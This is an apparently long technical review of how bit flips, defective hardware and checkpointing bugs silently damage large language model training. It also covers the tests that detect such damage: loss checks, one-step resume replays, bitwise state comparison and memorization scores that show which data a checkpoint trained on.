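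*Exploring the Effects of Silent Data Corruption in Distributed Deep Learning Training* (Rojas, Pérez and Meneses, 2022) applied the same method to training across several machines and found that the model's weights were more sensitive to flips than the optimizer's moments.

### Weights that a model can't do without

Four of the flips in the table shrink the weight almost to zero, which is usually harmless, but there are exceptions. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight of Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, to zero. Perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on a standard collection of web text rose from 7.08 to 763.65, so the loss rose from 1.96 to 6.64. When they kept that weight and instead zeroed 7,000 of the largest other weights, some of them larger than it, perplexity rose only to 7.57, a loss increase of 0.07.

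The critical weight is in an early layer, where it multiplies an unusually large input. This produces a huge internal value that skip connections carry through all later layers at the same size. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight, the model's predictions shifted toward very common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the huge value by hand recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the model in other ways.

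The expansion helps explain such sensitivity. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, calculate that the curvature at these weights is larger by a factor of $M^2$, where $M$ measures how far the values there exceed the usual size. If $M$ is 1,000, the curvature is a million times larger, and the longest error that passes a loss test is 1,000 times shorter. (Zeroing the weight is too large a change for the expansion to predict the resulting loss, though.)

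Yu and colleagues found at most six of these weights in any model they examined, so a random flip in a model with seven billion weights will almost never hit one. If it did, the test would easily detect the damage. Subramanian and colleagues repeated the experiment with five models. Zeroing two weights of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1.28 billion weights, raised perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951. For two of the other models, perplexity became too large to represent.

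The same damage could look much milder on a benchmark. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo, zeroing two weights multiplied perplexity by about 4,400, but accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Someone who saw only the benchmark might mistake the damage for slightly poor training. Subramanian and colleagues point out that a model can still choose the likeliest of four fixed answers after damage that ruins its ability to generate text.

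It is unclear whether every model has such weights. In five other models, most of them newer, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two of the largest weights and saw no measurable effect. But they picked them by size, whereas Yu and colleagues had looked for spikes in the model's internal values. The result shows that size is a poor way to find critical weights, but the five models may still have some.

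### Faults injected during training

A fault during training can produce a wrong gradient, which can alter many weights at once, and later steps build on the result. Altenbernd and colleagues measured this by flipping bits in the inputs to a GPU's matrix multiplications while it trained a 60-million-parameter language model. They trained the model for 1,000 steps with each of ten random seeds. Without faults, its evaluation loss was 4.30 ± 0.006.

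They first flipped each bit position in turn, in about one in ten training steps. Flips in the mantissa and the sign had no noticeable effect, nor did flips in the three lowest exponent bits, which change a value by a factor of at most 16. Flips in the next two bits, which change it by factors of 256 and 65,536, raised the loss beyond its normal variation, and flips in the top three produced NaN values. The threshold for visible damage was therefore between a factor of 16 and a factor of 256, at least in this set-up.

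The place of the fault mattered as well. Errors in the forward pass usually disappeared with the batch that they affected. Nearly all measurable effects on the loss came from the backward pass, the part of the step that calculates the gradients. For one backward multiplication and the second-highest exponent bit, Altenbernd and colleagues varied how often the fault occurred and how long it lasted:

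| Faults during 1,000 steps | Final evaluation loss |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 ± 0.006 |
| Every step | 7.38 ± 0.073 |
| One step in 10 | 4.77 ± 0.046 |
| One step in 100 | 4.33 ± 0.018 |
| One step in 1,000 | 4.30 ± 0.003 |
| Once, for 3 steps in a row | 4.31 ± 0.006 |
| Once, for 5 steps in a row | 4.32 ± 0.007 |
| Once, for 9 steps in a row | 4.35 ± 0.009 |

Suppose a training team had only a separate healthy run for comparison. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the threshold for the gap between two runs is $4\times\sqrt{2}\times 0.006 = 0.034$. The average run with ten faulty steps in a thousand would pass, because its gap is 0.03. A run with a burst of three or five faulty steps would also pass, but one with a burst of nine would fail.

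In these runs, the loss rose after a burst, and further training brought it back down to slightly above its earlier level. The weights did not return to where they would have been without the burst. In the broader series of runs, across 15 different matrix multiplications, every injected fault left weights that differed from those of the fault-free run with the same seed, although the loss mostly stayed close to normal. A larger difference in the weights did not always mean a higher loss, as one would expect if the direction of an error matters more than its size.

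Gradient clipping, a standard safeguard that scales down any gradient above a set size, can also hide a fault. If one wrong value makes the measured size of the gradient infinite, the scaling factor is zero, and clipping erases the entire gradient. The optimizer then moves the weights using only its running average of past gradients. In a large cluster, this wastes one step's work on thousands of chips, but the loss may hardly change.

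Altenbernd and colleagues also trained larger models for 10,000 steps, with a fault lasting one to five steps about every 100 steps. They chose the most harmful locations for the faults and avoided bits that would cause many NaN values. The evaluation loss rose from 3.50 to 3.61 at 60 million parameters, from 3.25 to 3.37 at 350 million, and from 3.26 to 3.34 at 1.3 billion.

These gaps are large for a loss test, but a team can notice them only with a reference. A loss of 3.61 is normal for a 60-million-parameter model earlier in training. The damaged models had roughly the loss of healthy ones 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. Without a healthy run or expected value to compare against, a team would have a model that had learned a bit more slowly than it should.

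These experiments all ran on a single GPU, at fault rates far above those in production. Averaging gradients over many replicas would dilute an error from one of them, but not always enough. For example, a gradient value that is 65,536 times too large on one replica would still be about 64 times too large after averaging over 1,024 replicas.

### Training on machines that are really defective

Deliberate bit flips may not resemble the errors that worn or badly made chips produce. Ma and colleagues provide better evidence of those errors by pairing fifteen defective machines with healthy ones. On the worst machine, an average of 2.9% of the attention layers' output values were wrong, while some others made almost no errors. Errors tended to come in bursts.

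To see how such errors affect a single update, Ma and colleagues copied the healthy machine's weights to the defective one after every step, so that each step started from identical states. They then compared the gradients. With $g'$ the gradient from the defective machine and $g$ the correct one, they calculated

$$\frac{\lVert g'-g\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

at each step and took the largest value for each machine. The worst machine reached 5.1%, and most stayed below 2%. Gradients from a batch of text are noisy estimates to begin with, so an error of this size is easy for training to absorb. The true errors may have been somewhat larger, because pausing to compare results puts less load on the chips, and Ma and colleagues observed that this made corruption rarer.

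Each pair of machines, one healthy and one defective, then trained a language model from scratch without any correction. The loss on every defective machine was nearly identical to the loss on its healthy counterpart, but their weights drifted further and further apart. One defective machine matched its counterpart exactly for 450 steps, then made its first error and quickly diverged. Another consistently produced errors in both the layer outputs and the gradients, yet its loss curve showed no sign of them.

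The results were different when Ma and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral-7B, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On CosmosQA, a reading comprehension test, the healthy machine's model reached 90.79% accuracy, and most of the defective machines produced similar results. But one produced a model with zero accuracy, which is worse than guessing, so the model had presumably stopped giving usable answers.

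A sudden spike in the loss near the end of training ruined the CosmosQA model. The loss also spiked on other machines, but earlier, and those models recovered in the remaining steps. The final accuracy depended on both the size and the timing of the spike. On OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, every machine's loss followed the healthy curve. The machine with the late CosmosQA spike produced a normal OpenbookQA model, with an accuracy of 84.7%, compared with 83.8% on the healthy machine.

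Later experiments at Amazon tested when corruption becomes visible, using twelve defective machines. With a moderate learning rate and a $\beta_2$ of 0.95, the worst final loss was 0.17% higher than on a healthy machine, a difference of less than 0.005. Raising $\beta_2$ to 0.999, the default in PyTorch, made training less stable even on a healthy machine. The worst loss was then 3.08% higher than the healthy loss, and six machines exceeded the healthy loss by more than 0.5%.

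A tenfold increase in the learning rate had a stronger effect. Five machines did clearly worse than the healthy one, and training diverged on one of the five (the loss rose and did not come back down). Yet the healthy machine got its best result at this learning rate, out of the three tested. A team that tunes its settings on healthy hardware can therefore choose ones that tolerate corruption poorly.

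The damage also depended on the stage of training. With the same high learning rate, the worst gap shrank to 0.05% when the machines started from a healthy checkpoint at step 2,000, after the learning rate had warmed up to its full value. This suggests checking more often during warm-up. Model size also mattered. One machine showed no corruption with the standard model but produced NaN values with a wider one. Skipping the steps with NaN values did not prevent that run from diverging after about 1,500 steps.

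### Is the drift itself damage?

The weights in Ma and colleagues' experiment may have drifted for a harmless reason or a worrying one. The harmless reason is that training is chaotic. Any tiny change, even to the order of the data, sends the weights along a different path, and many paths lead to equally good models.

The machines differed by many orders of magnitude in how often they made errors, but on most of them the weights drifted at similar rates. If the drift came from errors accumulating, the machines with more errors should have drifted faster. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors mainly trigger the divergence and that the shape of the loss surface then drives it.

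On CosmosQA, a model fine-tuned on one of the defective machines answered 6.2% of the questions differently from the healthy machine's model. A second model from the healthy machine, trained with a different random seed for shuffling the data, differed on 6.7%. Except in the ruined model, corruption changed the answers no more than a new seed did.

Some of the drift may be real damage that these tests are too coarse to find. On a set of mathematics questions, changing the seed altered 57% of the answers. The models' accuracy there was below 40%, so many of the answers were probably close to guesses. With that much variation from chance, corruption could spoil a further few percent without standing out. Ma and colleagues also compared answers only for fine-tuned models. Their pretrained models could have lost rare knowledge or skills even with a nearly identical average loss.

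The harmless explanation seems more likely for the pretraining runs, because it accounts for the similar drift rates and no measurement showed a loss of quality. But a machine that has caused harmless drift for weeks can still cause a spike later, so evidence of corruption is a reason to replace the machine even if the checkpoint is fine.

The distance between two sets of weights is therefore a poor measure of damage. A distance of exactly zero proves that the weights are identical, but a large distance may mean only that the two runs diverged long ago.

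### When the training loss is normal and the model is not

Most of these experiments tracked the training loss, which a run produces anyway. In some cases, the training loss looks healthy and the problem shows up only on held-out data.

Subramanian and colleagues tested whether a model can learn by changing only its most important weights. They trained between 100 and 8,192 of these weights in OLMo-1B and froze the rest. The training loss fell as expected, but perplexity on validation text rose sharply, and accuracy on ARC-Easy dropped from 60.65% to about 25%, the level of guessing. In a control run, training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised accuracy to 64.18%. The damage came from a design choice and not a hardware fault, but it shows that training loss can fall normally while a model is badly damaged.

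Hardware faults can have the same result. *Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators* (He, 2023) simulated more than 2.9 million faults in an AI chip that was training various networks, most of them for image recognition. Depending on the network, 82.3% to 90.3% of the faults had no significant effect on the final accuracy. In most of these harmless cases, accuracy was slightly higher than without the fault, perhaps because a little noise can help a network generalize. Faults in exponent bits again did disproportionate harm. The circuits that hold the top two exponent bits make up 5.5% of the chip's storage elements but caused 31.9% to 44.3% of the bad outcomes.

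In one type of failure, accuracy on the training data stayed normal while accuracy on test data fell. The cause was batch normalization, a common component of image networks that rescales the values passing between layers. During training, it calculates their variance from the current batch. For testing, it uses a stored running average instead:

$$V_{t+1} = \beta V_t + (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{Var}_t,$$

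where $\mathrm{Var}_t$ is the variance in the current batch. A fault could push $V$ to $10^{18}$ or more. Training never uses $V$, so the training results stay normal, but at test time the network divides by the square root of a hugely inflated variance, and the signal all but disappears.

The error fades as new batches enter the average. With $\beta = 0.9$, a $V$ of $10^{18}$ takes about 390 steps to fall to 1, and with $\beta = 0.99$ it takes about 4,100. A normal run of the network lasted 1,960 steps, and He followed the damaged runs for at most twice as long. This fits his observation that the failure appeared only in the version with $\beta = 0.99$.

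Large language models generally normalize each token separately and keep no such average, so this failure should not affect them. But an error in any value that a program stores during training and uses only afterwards can still leave the training loss looking normal. A held-out test can find such an error if it runs the model exactly as a user would, with the stored values in place.

Held-out loss can also look normal at first and get worse later. He et al. found faults that put values between about $10^9$ and $10^{19}$ into the optimizer's running averages. Training accuracy then declined over the next 10 to 100 steps and stayed low. Rolling back to the last checkpoint is not a reliable fix, because a checkpoint saved at the start of the decline already contains the faulty averages.

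AdamW delays the effect of a faulty gradient on the loss because it divides the first moment by the square root of the second, which largely cancels out the gradient's size. With the default settings, even an arbitrarily large error moves a weight by only about $0.1/\sqrt{0.001} \approx 3.2$ times the learning rate in the first step. A checkpoint saved right after that step has nearly correct weights and a nearly normal held-out loss, but its moments are wrong by many orders of magnitude.

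## What happens to the parts of a checkpoint that a loss test never reads?

A forward pass uses only the weights, so the held-out loss is the same whether the optimizer moments, random-number state, step counter and data position are correct, out of date or missing. A loss test at load cannot detect damage to these parts, however strict its threshold, and the damage does harm only once training continues.

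The parts of a checkpoint that a loss test never reads make up most of the file. *BitSnap* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts a full checkpoint of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 at 2.3 terabytes. The weights that the forward pass uses take two bytes each, or 0.35 terabytes in total, so a loss test reads about 15% of the file.

Part of the rest is a second copy of the weights. Mixed-precision training usually keeps a 16-bit copy for the forward and backward passes and a 32-bit master copy for the optimizer. After each update, the program overwrites the 16-bit copy with a rounded version of the master. If a checkpoint contains a sound 16-bit copy and a damaged master, the loss at load is normal, and the first update replaces the sound weights with damaged ones. (Some programs rebuild the 16-bit copy from the master when they load, in which case a loss test does cover the master.)

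Released software has lost whole components this way. Tanaka's *fix checkpointing/loading of z0+bf16* corrected a bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. With one combination of settings, DeepSpeed neither saved nor loaded the optimizer state, so a restart lost the step counter and both moments.

AdamW's formula shows what happens next if all three restart from zero. In the first step, $\hat m = g$ and $\sqrt{\hat v} = |g|$, so every weight moves by the full learning rate in whatever direction one noisy gradient points. Normally, much of the noise cancels in $m$. If the gradients are pure noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard deviation of $m$ is

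$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}} \approx 0.23\,\sigma$$

for $\beta_1 = 0.9$. The first step after the restart is therefore about 4.4 times as long as usual.

### How pieces from different steps end up together

On a cluster, each machine writes its own pieces of the state. Suppose one machine crashes before it writes its pieces for step 1,000, and its storage still holds those from the previous save. A loader that takes the newest piece from every machine then assembles a state that the run never had.

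Borrill models this by assuming that each of $n$ pieces is current with probability $q$ and otherwise old. The chance that all are current is $q^n$, the chance that all are old is $(1-q)^n$, and

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1-q^n-(1-q)^n.$$

In the earlier example, $q = 0.9999$ and $n = 4{,}000$, so $q^n$ is 0.67 and almost a third of the checkpoints are mixed. With 10,000 pieces, $q^n$ falls to 0.37.

Borrill counts the pieces for a 70-billion-parameter model split 8 ways within layers and 4 ways between them, with 64 data-parallel groups that process different batches. Multiplying these gives 2,048 weight pieces, and the moments add twice as many. This total is right only if each group stores a different part of the weights. In some set-ups the groups hold identical copies, so the program needs to save only 32 weight pieces.

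The formula also assumes that pieces fail independently. Positive correlation raises the chance of a complete save, contrary to Borrill's remark. For two pieces, the probability that both are current is $q^2$ plus their covariance, so it exceeds $q^2$ when the correlation is positive. If the 4,000 pieces sit on 500 machines and the eight pieces on each machine always succeed or fail together, the probability of a complete save rises from 0.67 to $0.9999^{500} \approx 0.95$. If all 4,000 succeed or fail together, it is 0.9999. A congested network might reduce this probability by lowering $q$, but that is a separate effect from correlation.

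The bigger omission is a commit protocol, a procedure that prevents the loader from using an incomplete save. Gaffney, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Orbax*, describe the one in Google's checkpointing library for the JAX framework:

1. Every machine writes its pieces to a temporary location.
2. When all of them have finished, one designated machine merges their indexes into a single index for the whole checkpoint.
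3. Only then does Orbax mark the checkpoint as complete, either by renaming the directory in one indivisible operation or by adding a marker file.

With such a protocol, a save succeeds with probability $q^n$. A failed save loses the training done since the last complete checkpoint, but it doesn't produce a mixed checkpoint.

Peng and colleagues use a similar rule for checkpoints in memory. In their example, four GPUs save every 20 steps, and one of them fails to copy its state at step 100. After the restart, three GPUs report step 100 as their latest complete step and one reports step 80, so the program deletes the step-100 pieces and all four GPUs load step 80.

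*ByteCheckpoint* (2024) reports that the usual synchronization, which waits for every machine, stalled training on about 10,000 GPUs for about 20 seconds per save until its developers moved the check to the background.

A marker is also unreliable if the checkpoint's data has not reached the disk. *Crash-Consistent Checkpointing for AI Training on macOS/APFS* (2025) warns that renaming a file does not guarantee that its contents have been written there. They may still be in the operating system's memory, and a crash can then leave a checkpoint that loads without an error but contains wrong data. The program has to force both the file and its parent directory to disk before it reports success.

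### When every piece arrives and the steps still differ

A commit protocol establishes that every machine finished writing, but not that they all wrote the same step, because training may continue while the program copies the state. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) copies the state to the host computer's memory during the next step's forward and backward passes. This is safe because weights and moments change only in the update at the end of the step. If the copy is still running when the update begins, a single file can contain values from before and after the update.

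*GoCkpt* (2025) deliberately copies different parts of a checkpoint at different training steps to avoid interrupting training. It also saves the gradients from those steps. The host processor then uses them to apply the missing AdamW updates to the parts copied early, until every part has reached the same step. A checkpoint that mixes steps can therefore be repaired if the missing gradients are still available.

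A bug can also produce a mixture without a crash. To save time, some programs let each GPU update its own share of the weights and fetch the other shares only when the next forward pass needs them. A save between the update and the fetch can store old weights with new moments. Subramaniam (2025), in *fix*, changed NVIDIA's NeMo RL software to synchronize the weights before each save. Without this change, the loss spiked when training resumed.

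Writing the step number into every piece and comparing the numbers at load takes little work and guards against pieces left over from a crash. It would not have caught the NeMo RL bug, because the step number would have been correct even though the contents were old.

Checking the weights may not help much either. Peng and colleagues found that only 15% of the 16-bit weights of GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, differed between steps 500 and 501. Rounding erased most of the changes. A piece of the weights that is one step old is therefore mostly identical to the current one, and may barely change the loss. Checking the moments is more useful, because nearly all of them change at every step and programs usually store them in 32 bits.

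### A first moment that is one step old

Borrill works through a checkpoint in which the weights and second moments are current but the first moment is one step behind. Let $m$ be the old moment, $g$ the gradient that it missed, and $h$ the gradient of the first step after loading. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the correct moment at the save is $m' = 0.9m + 0.1g$. The next step should produce $0.9m' + 0.1h$ but instead produces $0.9m + 0.1h$. The difference is

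$$0.9\,(m'-m) = 0.9\times 0.1\,(g-m) = 0.09\,(g-m).$$

Borrill gives the error from a missed update as $0.09g$. He omits $m$, although the missed update would also have shrunk the old moment by a tenth. Including $m$ matters most when gradients are steady. If $g$ equals $m$, missing the update changes nothing, but his formula gives an error of 9% of the gradient. When gradients are mostly noise, $m$ is small compared with $g$ and the two formulas nearly agree.

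In the pure-noise case, an error of 9% of a gradient throws the first update off by around 40% of its usual length, because the error is about 0.09$\sigma$ and a typical moment is only 0.23$\sigma$.

Borrill also writes that the error compounds in later steps. Its direct effect fades, because each step multiplies what is left by 0.9. Summed over all later steps, it comes to

$$0.09\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots)(g-m) = 0.9\,(g-m),$$

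roughly the contribution of a single batch. The weights will follow a slightly different path from then on, but a one-step lag in $m$ is unlikely to harm the model.

A leftover piece would usually come from the previous save, hundreds of steps earlier. An old first moment has almost nothing in common with the correct one, so the error in the first update is about 1.3 times as long as a usual update. An old second moment $v$ can do more lasting harm if gradients have grown or shrunk since that save, because $v$ averages over about a thousand steps and recovers slowly.

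Borrill's own held-out loss test can't detect any of these errors, because the weights are correct.

### Training one step on the recorded batch

A one-step resume test checks the optimizer's moments by using them in an update. The original run saves a checkpoint, continues training, and records the examples in its next batch, the loss on them, the gradient, and the weights after the update. The program later loads the checkpoint, trains for one step on the same batch, and compares its results with the record in that order.

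| Comparison | Likely fault if this is the first mismatch |
|---|---|
| Batch identity | Data position, or the random-number state if it controls shuffling |
| Loss | Weights, or the random-number state if the model randomly switches off parts of itself in training (dropout) |
| Gradient | Leftover values in the gradient buffers, or the code for the backward pass |
| Updated weights | Moments, step counter, learning-rate schedule or master copy |

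For the first comparison, the restored data loader has to choose the batch itself. If it chooses the wrong one, the program should log the fault and supply the recorded batch directly, because the other comparisons are valid only on the same text.

NVIDIA's *Checkpointing*, the documentation for its Megatron-Bridge training software, describes one supported data loader that saves a separate position in the data for each data-parallel group. If a single group's file is missing, loading stops with an error, because continuing would change the data order. But if the whole folder is missing, the loader only logs a message and starts again from the beginning of the data. The model would then pass any loss test at load but train on its earliest text a second time.

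When only the updated weights differ, how they differ narrows down the cause. A step counter reset to 1 multiplies the gradient part of every weight's update by the same factor, about 0.32 with AdamW's default settings, and leaves weight decay unchanged. A wrong learning rate scales the gradient part and weight decay equally. Stale moments change the updates by amounts that vary from weight to weight.

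The comparison should use the 32-bit master weights. Near 0.02, neighboring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding erases an update of 0.000005, whether the update is right or wrong. Wen and colleagues found a program in which this rounding was itself the fault. It updated bfloat16 weights directly, without a master copy, at a learning rate of 0.000005. The loss looked normal even though 92% of the sampled weights that a step should have changed kept their old value.

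An absolute tolerance can miss corruption in very small values. *Checkmate* keeps a copy of the training state on separate machines. It compared the weights and optimizer state in this copy with those on the training machines to eight decimal places and found no discrepancies. This tolerance is strict for weights but would be a poor test of Adam's second moments. A typical gradient of 0.00001 gives a second moment $v$ of $10^{-10}$, which is zero to eight decimal places, so a checkpoint with every such moment missing would pass. A relative tolerance or an exact comparison avoids this problem.

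Exact comparison is impossible when the program deliberately stores the moments with less precision. *Guarded Compression of Adam Optimizer State with Shared-Gradient Bounds* (2026) therefore tests compressed moments by the first update after loading, on the same batches as the uncompressed version. All 120 test conditions passed. This test is useful because Peng and colleagues warn that more aggressive compression can make the loss jump on resuming, and that recovery can take hundreds or thousands of steps.

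Replaying a single training step can still miss some faults. While the learning rate is constant, a lost schedule position has no effect until the rate should start to fall. Late in training, a step counter off by thousands barely changes the bias correction. A model without dropout may not use the random-number state during the step. Replaying a longer stretch would reveal some of these faults, but comparing the stored values directly is quicker. If the run crashed during the first step after the checkpoint, there is no complete record to test against, so direct comparison is the main option left.

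### Comparing whole states at Amazon

Plumbline, the system that Wen and colleagues described in November 2026, makes this direct comparison at Amazon with the bitwise save-and-resume check mentioned earlier, using the live state as the reference. Comparing the loaded state with the file instead would miss a bug like DeepSpeed's, because a component that the program never saved is also missing from the file. The check doesn't show whether the live state was correct.

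Three other checks in Plumbline concern the weights:

- **Loading.** It fills every parameter with NaN before the load, as described earlier. The same trick could work for moments, though the NaN would reach the weights only in the first update.
- **Export.** It trains for one step at a learning rate of 0, exports the model, and requires the exported weights to equal the original ones bit by bit. In AdamW, the learning rate multiplies both the gradient part and the weight decay, so the step exercises the training code without changing any weight.
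- **One training step.** It compares the gradient $g$ with a gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ from the model's official code, which runs in 32-bit arithmetic on an ordinary processor.

The gradient comparison uses the noise limit described earlier. For each component of the model, such as attention or the experts, Plumbline flags a fault when

$$\frac{\lVert g-g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert} > 4\max(F_1,F_2),$$

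where $F_1$ is the difference between two identical runs and $F_2$ the difference between 16-bit and 32-bit versions of the reference. The factor of four applies only to this check. Where a tolerance could hide a fault, Plumbline deliberately introduces that fault into a copy of the data and accepts the check only if it catches it.

Wen and colleagues ran these and other checks on 13 combinations of model and training framework. A coding agent chose and ran the tests, and a human reviewer confirmed each finding. They sorted the 61 problems, 32 of them silent, into seven patterns:

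| Failure pattern | Problems | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens or loss masks differ from the official release | 12 | 11 |
| Layers fail when split across GPUs, or with packed documents or other kernels | 14 | 6 |
| Failures depend on text length | 9 | 1 |
| Optimizer updates get lost or go wrong | 7 | 4 |
| The resumed state differs from the checkpoint | 5 | 5 |
| Converting the checkpoint alters it | 10 | 5 |
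| Jobs on several machines hang or fail to start | 4 | 0 |

Fifteen of the problems, ten of them silent, involved resuming from a checkpoint or converting it. The five resumption faults affected learning-rate schedules, data positions, optimizer step counts and an embedding table (the weights that turn tokens into numbers). Of these, a loss test at load checks only the embedding table. Two frameworks had conversion faults that left a lookup table out of the exported model, which nobody would notice until they tried to use the export.

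Checks against a trusted reference were the first to find 29 of the 32 silent problems. Full training runs, which Plumbline judged by whether they followed their recipe and stayed stable, were the first to find 21 problems, only one of them silent. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed that test. These figures are a good reason to compare parts separately, but the total of 32 leaves out silent faults that no check caught, so 29 out of 32 is not a detection rate.

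### A lost step count

One resumption fault affected GLM-5.3-Flash when the program kept the optimizer state in the host computer's memory to save space on the GPU. After a restart, the optimizer did not restore its step count. If it restores the moments but counts from zero again, the gradient part of the $k$-th update after the restart has the wrong size by a factor of

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^k}}{1-\beta_1^k}.$$

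With the default settings, the update is 0.32 times its normal size in the first step and falls to 0.15 times around the twelfth. It recovers to 0.31 after 100 steps, 0.80 after 1,000 and 0.97 after 3,000. Weight decay stays at full strength throughout. The model learns too slowly for a thousand steps or more, but training does not crash.

Megatron-Bridge's 1% limit for resumed runs would have caught the resulting 3.7% gap in the loss, but only after training had continued long enough to produce it. The bitwise comparison found the fault when the checkpoint was loaded, by detecting one wrong number.

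### Experts loaded sideways

The transposed expert matrices in gpt-oss-20b came from a conversion fault. NVIDIA's *bridge.models.gpt_oss.gpt_oss_bridge*, the documentation for its conversion code, explains how such an error can arise. The model's 16-bit format and its 4-bit format, MXFP4, store these matrices in opposite orientations, so the code must transpose them when it loads the 16-bit version but not the 4-bit one. The code can infer the orientation of most matrices from their shape, but these are square, so their shape is the same in either orientation.

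NVIDIA's documentation warns against omitting the transposition for the 16-bit version. Wen and colleagues found the opposite error in a load of the 4-bit version, which transposed matrices that were already in the right orientation.

Many checks would miss this error. Filling the parameters with NaN before loading doesn't reveal it, because the loader writes a value to every position. Transposing a matrix only moves its values around, so their sum, average, spread and largest value stay the same. An export comparison can also miss the error if the export code transposes the matrices back. Once a run has started from the wrong weights, its later checkpoints save and load bit for bit.

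Wen and colleagues found the fault by reading the conversion code, and the comparison of one step's gradients with the official implementation confirmed it.

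## Can a checkpoint show which training data produced it?

A checkpoint can load bit for bit, contain all its optimizer moments and predict text well, and still come from a different step than its label says or from a run that skipped part of its data. Language models predict a text slightly better when they have recently trained on it, which is a clue to such mix-ups.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) turned this clue into a set of tests in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They designed the tests for an inspector checking a developer's claim about what data went into a model, when the developer may be lying. The inspector receives the claimed data in training order, along with the checkpoints, and looks for contradictions between them. A training team can run the same tests on its own checkpoints, where the likely cause of a contradiction is a bug.

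### The memorization score

Divide a run into segments and save a checkpoint $W_i$ after segment $i$. Let $L(d,W)$ be the loss of model $W$ on example $d$, and $D_v$ a set of held-out examples. The memorization score is

$$M(d,W) = \operatorname*{mean}_{d'\in D_v} L(d',W) - L(d,W).$$

A score of 0.5 means that the model's loss on $d$ is 0.5 below its average loss on held-out text. That may be because the model has trained on $d$, or because $d$ is easy to predict. Choi and colleagues therefore also calculate how much the score jumps over a segment:

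$$\Delta M(d,i) = M(d,W_i) - M(d,W_{i-1}).$$

If the average held-out loss falls from 3.20 to 3.18 over a segment while the loss on $d$ falls from 2.70 to 2.62, the score rises from 0.50 to 0.56. The increase of 0.06 is how much more the model improved on $d$ than on text in general. As in the paired loss test, the difficulty of $d$ mostly cancels out.

### What a healthy run looks like

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens of web pages, which was slightly less than one pass over the collection. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided training into 18 segments, and calculated the average score of each segment's examples at every checkpoint.

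For each segment, the score was highest at the checkpoint saved right after training on it. The peaks reached about 0.06, and the scores fell gradually over later checkpoints. When Choi and colleagues scored the model against a random data order it had not trained on, the pattern disappeared. In a run that went through its data twice, in a new random order each time, the peaks appeared in both passes.

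A random 1% of each segment was enough to see the pattern, and sometimes 0.1% was. If each example has 1,024 tokens, the usual length for GPT-2, then 1% of a segment is 4,800 examples. The program computes the loss on four samples of this size per segment: the segment's examples at the checkpoints before and after it, some held-out examples, and some examples from the whole run, which a test of data order needs. With a forward pass at about a third of a training step's compute, the total is

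$$4\times 0.01\times\tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.3\%$$

of the cost of training.

The pattern was clearer in larger models and fainter toward the end of training, when the learning rate is low and each batch changes the weights less. Choi and colleagues tested Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, measuring the share of a segment's examples that had a jump above the held-out median. This share would be 50% if the model had memorized nothing. Among the last checkpoints, it was at most about 51.5% for the smallest model but reached about 90% for the largest.

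This difference greatly affects the sample size needed. A Pythia segment of 1,000 steps has about a million examples, so a 1% sample has about 10,000. A result of 51.5% on that sample is only three standard errors above chance, and on a 10% sample it would be almost ten. A result of 90% would be four standard errors above chance with just 25 examples.

Today's leading models are far larger than any of these, which should help. They also train with larger batches, which may hurt, because each example contributes less to an update. Potts (2026), in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, reviews experiments in which models saw a passage once and could later recite much more of it when the batch had 8 sequences than when it had 128.

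### How much data did the run skip?

An average score can hide skipped data, because if a run skipped a tenth of a segment, the other nine tenths would still raise the average. Choi and colleagues therefore look at the examples with the smallest jumps.

Choose a small fraction $p$, such as 0.1, and find the cutoff below which a fraction $p$ of the held-out jumps lie. Let $F$ be the fraction of the segment's examples with jumps below the same cutoff. An example that the model trained on rarely has such a small jump, so $F$ should be much smaller than $p$. In the GPT-2 run it was as low as about 0.001 for $p = 0.1$. (The formula that Choi and colleagues print for this count has its inequality reversed and would count the best-remembered examples. The definition here follows their description in words.)

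Now suppose that the run skipped a random fraction $\kappa$ of the segment. The skipped examples behave like held-out ones, so a fraction $p$ of them falls below the cutoff. The new fraction is

$$F' = (1-\kappa)F + \kappa p \ge \kappa p,$$

and dividing by $p$ gives an upper bound on the skipped fraction:

$$R = \frac{F'}{p} \ge \kappa.$$

With $F = 0.001$, $p = 0.1$ and 5% of the data skipped, $F'$ is about 0.006 and $R$ is 0.06, compared with an $R$ of 0.01 when no data is skipped. In a sample of 4,800 examples, roughly 29 would fall below the cutoff instead of 5, a difference well beyond chance.

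Choi and colleagues simulated runs that skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment. With 1% samples and 20 random seeds, they could consistently use the ratio to distinguish even the 5% case from complete training. The ratio was sometimes slightly below the true skipped fraction, because skipped examples don't fall below the cutoff at a rate of exactly $p$.

A high ratio doesn't prove that the run skipped any data. If a model trained on the whole segment but shows no memorization of it, $F'$ equals $p$ and $R$ equals 1, just as if the run had skipped the whole segment. Choi and colleagues treat a high ratio as a reason to re-run the segment.

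A run can plausibly skip data by accident, as in the earlier example where Megatron-Bridge's data loader started again from the beginning of the data. After another 1,000 steps, the examples that should have come next would show no jump, and the examples from the start of the run would show a second jump.

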